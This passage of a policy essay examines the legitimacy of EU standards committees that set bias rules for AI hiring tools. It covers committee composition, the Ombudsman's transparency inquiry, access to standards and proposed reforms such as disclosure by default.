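Some tools will be exempt for longer. According to the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still sell it to private employers in 2030 without having examined its data under Article 10. A significant change to the design would end the exemption, which gives the supplier a reason to delay improvements, including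 any that would reduce bias.

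## Who may settle value questions in a standard

The experts who drafted the European standard on bias decided that providers should look for groups at risk in the EU Charter and should have to show that their systems are acceptable. No voter chose these experts, and a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects can't replace them. Critics of standards bodies see a problem of legitimacy here, meaning the right to make decisions that other people have to live with. Their argument has four steps:

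1. Standards on bias settle contested moral questions.
2. People who answer to those affected should settle contested moral questions.
3. Members of standards committees do not answer to those affected.
4. Therefore standards committees should not settle these questions.

### Do standards settle moral questions?

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it described harmonised standards as "precise technical solutions". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the Act in effect delegates political decisions to the standards bodies.

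Even the choice of an average can involve a moral decision. Gornet and Maxwell discuss a NIST study of ways to compare a facial recognition system's error rates across groups. Some measures compare the best-served group with the worst-served, and a slight change in the test can alter the result completely. Others use the average for all groups, which is more stable. Suppose one system gets 3% of cases wrong in each of four groups, while another gets 1% wrong in three groups and 9% in the fourth. Both average 3%. A committee that chose the average would be deciding that good results for three groups can make up for bad results in the fourth.

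Other parts of a standard settle technical questions that have right and wrong answers, such as how to calculate a confidence interval. But a committee that leaves a moral question open, as ISO and IEC do with acceptance criteria, still decides who will answer it, usually the company selling the system. The first premise is therefore true of part of every bias standard, even if its drafters tried to avoid taking a view on what is fair.

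### Who should settle them?

The second premise is too strong. Judges settle moral questions in discrimination cases, and the losing side can't vote them out. Most people accept this because judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and apply laws that a parliament can change. Answering to voters also has dangers, and discrimination law exists partly because a majority may care little about a small minority.

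A more defensible version would let decision-makers settle value questions if they answer directly to the people affected, or if they work within limits set by someone who does and give public reasons that others can challenge. The European committee on AI works within such limits, because its standards have to fit the AI Act and the Charter. It does much worse at giving public reasons. Readers of the draft can see that it only recommends tests of real-world outcomes, but the minutes that might explain why are not public.

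No existing institution is accountable to everyone a standard affects. For example, a supplier that follows the European standard may sell the same hiring tool in India, where applicants cannot vote in European elections.

### Consensus, delegations and public comment

Standards bodies can respond to the third premise by pointing out that they work by consensus, include national delegations, and let outsiders comment on drafts. There is little public data on who drafts AI standards, so the 50 interviews by Roberts and Ziosi are useful. Their interviewees included people who write standards, people at rival organisations, and people who use the standards in government and business. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for variety, partly because insiders have an interest in defending their own institution. The interviews therefore show a range of experience but not how common each opinion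 is.

Committee members must object on technical grounds, and many interviewees doubted that this rule suits a subject like fairness. One said that committees tend to define a proper procedure instead of resolving the ethical question. Others were more optimistic, as long as committees offer fairly abstract technical guidance and do not prescribe ethical positions.

Consensus also depends on who is able to take part and object. Interviewees said that civil society organisations, smaller companies and countries in the Global South are under-represented because taking part takes a lot of time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. If those experts stop objecting only because they have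 run out of time, their opposition is no longer "sustained" and the committee may reach consensus.

National delegations to the ISO/IEC committee on AI differ in influence, even though each participating country has one vote. The committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Interviewees said that delegations from the Global North are far larger and more active, while members from the Global South often abstain. Some also said that large companies influence several countries' votes by placing experts in their national committees. But interviewees described one large developer, OpenAI, as largely absent.

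Public comment has some effect, as the early defeat of the European quality management draft showed. But people can comment only if they know that a draft exists and understand it. NIST and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, have tried inviting a wider range of people to comment on drafts. Some civil society interviewees, however, told Roberts and Ziosi that nothing short of full participation would give them meaningful influence.

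These procedures let outsiders question a committee, but accountability also requires possible consequences, and rejected applicants cannot impose any. The third premise is therefore largely true of ISO and IEC, but less clearly true in Europe, because the Commission supervises the work there.

### How far the Commission answers for a standard

The Commission decides whether to cite a harmonised standard and can reconsider the citation later. The European Parliament and member states can object formally but have no veto. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

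In February 2026 the European Commission described this supervision to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Seven of its officials were following the AI committee as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Voters can hold a standard to account indirectly, through the European Parliament and then the Commission, but the Commission's control is limited. The Commission says it can check whether a standard fits the law but has no power to interfere with its technical content. If officials treated a limit on the gap in selection rates as technical, nobody answerable to voters would have chosen that limit.

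The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The draft on bias lets the provider choose both the fairness measure and the tolerance, which is hard to reconcile with this criterion. If the committee chose them instead, the standard would be clearer, but the objection about legitimacy would be stronger.

### Who sits on the European committee

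Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, tried to count the AI committee's members by employer. In January 2025 it reported that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Civil society supplied 9%, according to Euronews (2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

Nobody outside the committee can easily check these figures. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. A head count also counts someone who never comes the same as someone who attends every meeting, and it does not show who a consultant's clients are.

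The committee's group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but both could be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Some experts may also not have replied. A list of members, their employers and the consultants' clients would largely settle the matter.

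Organisations outside big business hold some important positions. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group for the risk and quality management standards. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. All three can influence a draft, but the national standards bodies hold the formal vote.

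The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standards organisations and cites the code of conduct that participants hear about at every meeting. Under that code, participants who pass on information that is not in the official minutes must not reveal who said it, or that person's employer, unless the person agrees. This may help people speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to learn whether an employee of a company that sells hiring tools argued for a looser rule on those tools.

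### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the names of experts' employers, consultants would name their clients, minutes and working documents would be public, and membership would be better balanced.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry that September. Her letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, said that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The Commission replied that she had quoted the statement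 incompletely, and accepted that it has to monitor the process and check the results.

The Commission rejected the proposed rules, mainly because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In its view, such a rule would exclude companies that develop AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to ban those companies' employees, but it is no argument against publishing who employs them. The Commission objected to disclosure because someone would first have to assess its effect on the standards bodies' business model.

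The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the outcome, a decision on 25 November 2026 that there had been no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested how. The Ombudsman announced this request two days later.

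The finding weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committee. But it is about how the Commission acts under the current rules, so it does not show that the committee is balanced or that it should choose between ideas of fairness.

### What the Public.Resource.Org ruling changed

Standards bodies normally charge for their documents, including harmonised standards with legal effects. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

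The Court of Justice reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because people may need to read harmonised standards to check whether a product complies with the law. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the ruling does not seem to question the copyright in standards, and it left unclear whether the EU has to publish them all or only disclose them on request.

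The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, a rejected applicant is entitled to the quality management standard but not to the draft on bias. The Commission also considers that disclosing minutes and experts' contributions would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also extends to minutes and lists of participants.

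The ruling therefore helps people read a rule only after a committee has finished it, too late to influence the wording. It does not give them the records of any particular system, so an applicant could learn from the standard that the supplier had to set a tolerance, but not whether the supplier chose five percentage points or 15.

### Can a standard certify respect for a right?

Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the circumstances and takes a judge to decide. Their objection would apply even to a perfectly representative committee, since it would still write its standard in advance, without knowing the employer, the applicants or the employer's reasons for using a tool.

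The argument matters because of the CE mark, which a manufacturer puts on a product to declare that it complies with EU law. For hiring tools, the provider assesses compliance itself. Gornet and Maxwell cite research showing that people often mistake the mark for a guarantee of quality, and they mention seriously defective breast implants that carried it. Applicants could believe that a hiring tool with a CE mark doesn't discriminate, even if nobody outside the company has checked.

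A judge can find that a lift was dangerous even if it conformed to a safety standard, but engineers still find it useful to write down how much weight a cable must bear. Gornet and Maxwell think fairness is different because a numerical threshold would amount to an accepted level of discrimination. Companies could also use the threshold to call a system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

The objection is convincing if meeting a threshold proves that a system is lawful, but weaker if failing to meet it only triggers an investigation, as under the four-fifths rule. A rule requiring a company to examine every gap above five points would not permit it to discriminate by four.

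Leaving the decision to judges also has a drawback. A supplier has to decide whether to sell a tool before any judge has seen it, and most rejected applicants never go to court, so the supplier's own judgement stands until one does.

Gornet and Maxwell would still let standards committees define terms, explain how to calculate the known fairness measures, and set out how a company should carry out an impact assessment or what an ethics board can decide. Comparable scores would help buyers and might encourage suppliers to compete on fairness. But Gornet and Maxwell would not let a committee choose the right measure for a particular use, set a threshold or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The draft European standard follows much of this advice, but gives those choices to the provider rather than to a regulator or judge.

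If suppliers of hiring tools could choose which measure to publish, an official standard could also give authority to whichever one they chose. Requiring every supplier to report the same full set of measures would prevent this. The committee would still have to choose the measures in the set, but that would give it less power over the outcome than choosing which one a supplier has to satisfy.

### Three pathways for the committees

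*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three courses that European standards bodies could take. In the first, committees answer the hard moral questions themselves. This would give suppliers clear instructions, but the legitimacy argument counts against it.

In the second, committees look for a consensus that already exists and write it down. They avoid imposing their own views this way, but people disagree about fairness in hiring. *Standardised bias?* also questions whether committees can reach a consensus among stakeholders while methods for detecting and reducing bias remain unsettled. The likely result is wording vague enough for everyone to accept, which leaves the real decision to developers. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that such standards could also create a false sense of safety.

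They prefer the third course, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people close to the situation could make the moral decision with good information. The hiring tool's supplier would have to publish the gap in selection rates as well as the equal error rates. An employer and its works council could then decide whether the tool was acceptable for their workplace.

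This is the best of the three divisions of labour, because a committee of technical experts is well placed to decide how to measure a gap. But testing and reporting cost money, and a supplier that publishes a large gap may attract lawsuits. Local decision-makers also need time, expertise and the power to refuse. Many workplaces have no works council, so the decision would fall to an employer that may mainly want a cheap tool. New York's published audits suggest that disclosure achieves little if employers can decide that the duty doesn't apply to them.

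### Moving the decision to someone else

Legislators could make the main value choices and leave only the methods to standards. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to keep the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights out of standardisation. It also wants product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them.

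Having legislators set the fairness measure and threshold in law is the most direct answer to the legitimacy argument, but it is slow and rigid. EU legislators worked on the AI Act for about three years and still left both open. Because the right threshold depends on the use, they would have to set one for each use, and correcting a mistake would take another legislative process.

As a quicker alternative, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if harmonised standards are missing or do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, would then be openly responsible for the choice. However, its officials would need the technical knowledge that committees now provide, and a few civil servants could end up deciding with less discussion than a committee would. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use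 this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a new benchmarking institute could take up questions that the European committee avoids or answers badly. Roberts and Ziosi want ISO and IEC to concentrate on established, higher-level procedures and leave detailed tests of advanced AI to faster organisations, such as government AI security institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons.

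An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and faster organisations could keep tests up to date. But choosing what to test also means choosing between values. If an industry consortium decides what to test, the people affected may have even less influence than they have in a standards committee. A public institute would be easier to hold to account, but someone has to fund it and appoint its leaders.

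### Giving affected people more influence

Equality bodies know discrimination law and hear from people who believe they have suffered discrimination. Their European network, Equinet, already takes part in the AI committee's work. A formal role could require the committee to answer equality bodies' objections in writing before a vote, or let these bodies send a draft back.

Involving equality bodies in setting standards would bring in knowledge that engineers and companies often lack. It would also take staff away from complaints and could create a conflict of interest. An equality body that had approved a tolerance of 10 percentage points might later have to judge a complaint about a tool with a nine-point gap. It would be safer for equality bodies to advise on which groups to examine and what evidence a provider needs, without endorsing a specific tolerance.

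Outside audits would address a different weakness, the provider's freedom to assess its own system. An auditor can find a false calculation or an omitted group. But if the standard lets the provider set the tolerance, the auditor can only check whether the provider met it. Gornet and Maxwell add that the bodies authorised to assess products in the EU are mostly private, and that their accreditation covers technical competence, not expertise in fundamental rights. Small providers would also find audits harder to afford, and an auditor who depends on the provider for future work has a reason to be lenient.

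Another remedy is to pay for more civil society experts. The EU already gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental organisation ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover all of the organisations' standards work, not just AI. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, as well as better training.

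Money would narrow the gap between five hours a week and 80, but it would not make the process faster. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that new members reopened subjects on which the committee had nearly agreed. That can be frustrating, but a late objection may be the first the committee hears from the people a requirement affects. Funded experts do not necessarily represent those people. A consumer organisation, for example, may know a lot about product safety but little about how an ethnic minority experiences recruitment software.

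Publishing the names and employers of committee members, and the clients of consultants, would be much cheaper. Some experts might speak less freely or withdraw, and standards bodies would have to change their confidentiality rules. But the people affected by a harmonised standard have a strong claim to know who wrote it. Publishing the committee's reasons for its main value choices would also help, even if the full minutes stayed private.

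In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of European standard-setting. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to any change in the underlying regulation, so elected politicians will have a chance to say which questions committees may decide and what they must publish. The regulation also covers standards for many other products, and a long dispute about AI could delay changes needed for those products. The reform will probably also come too late for the first bias standard.
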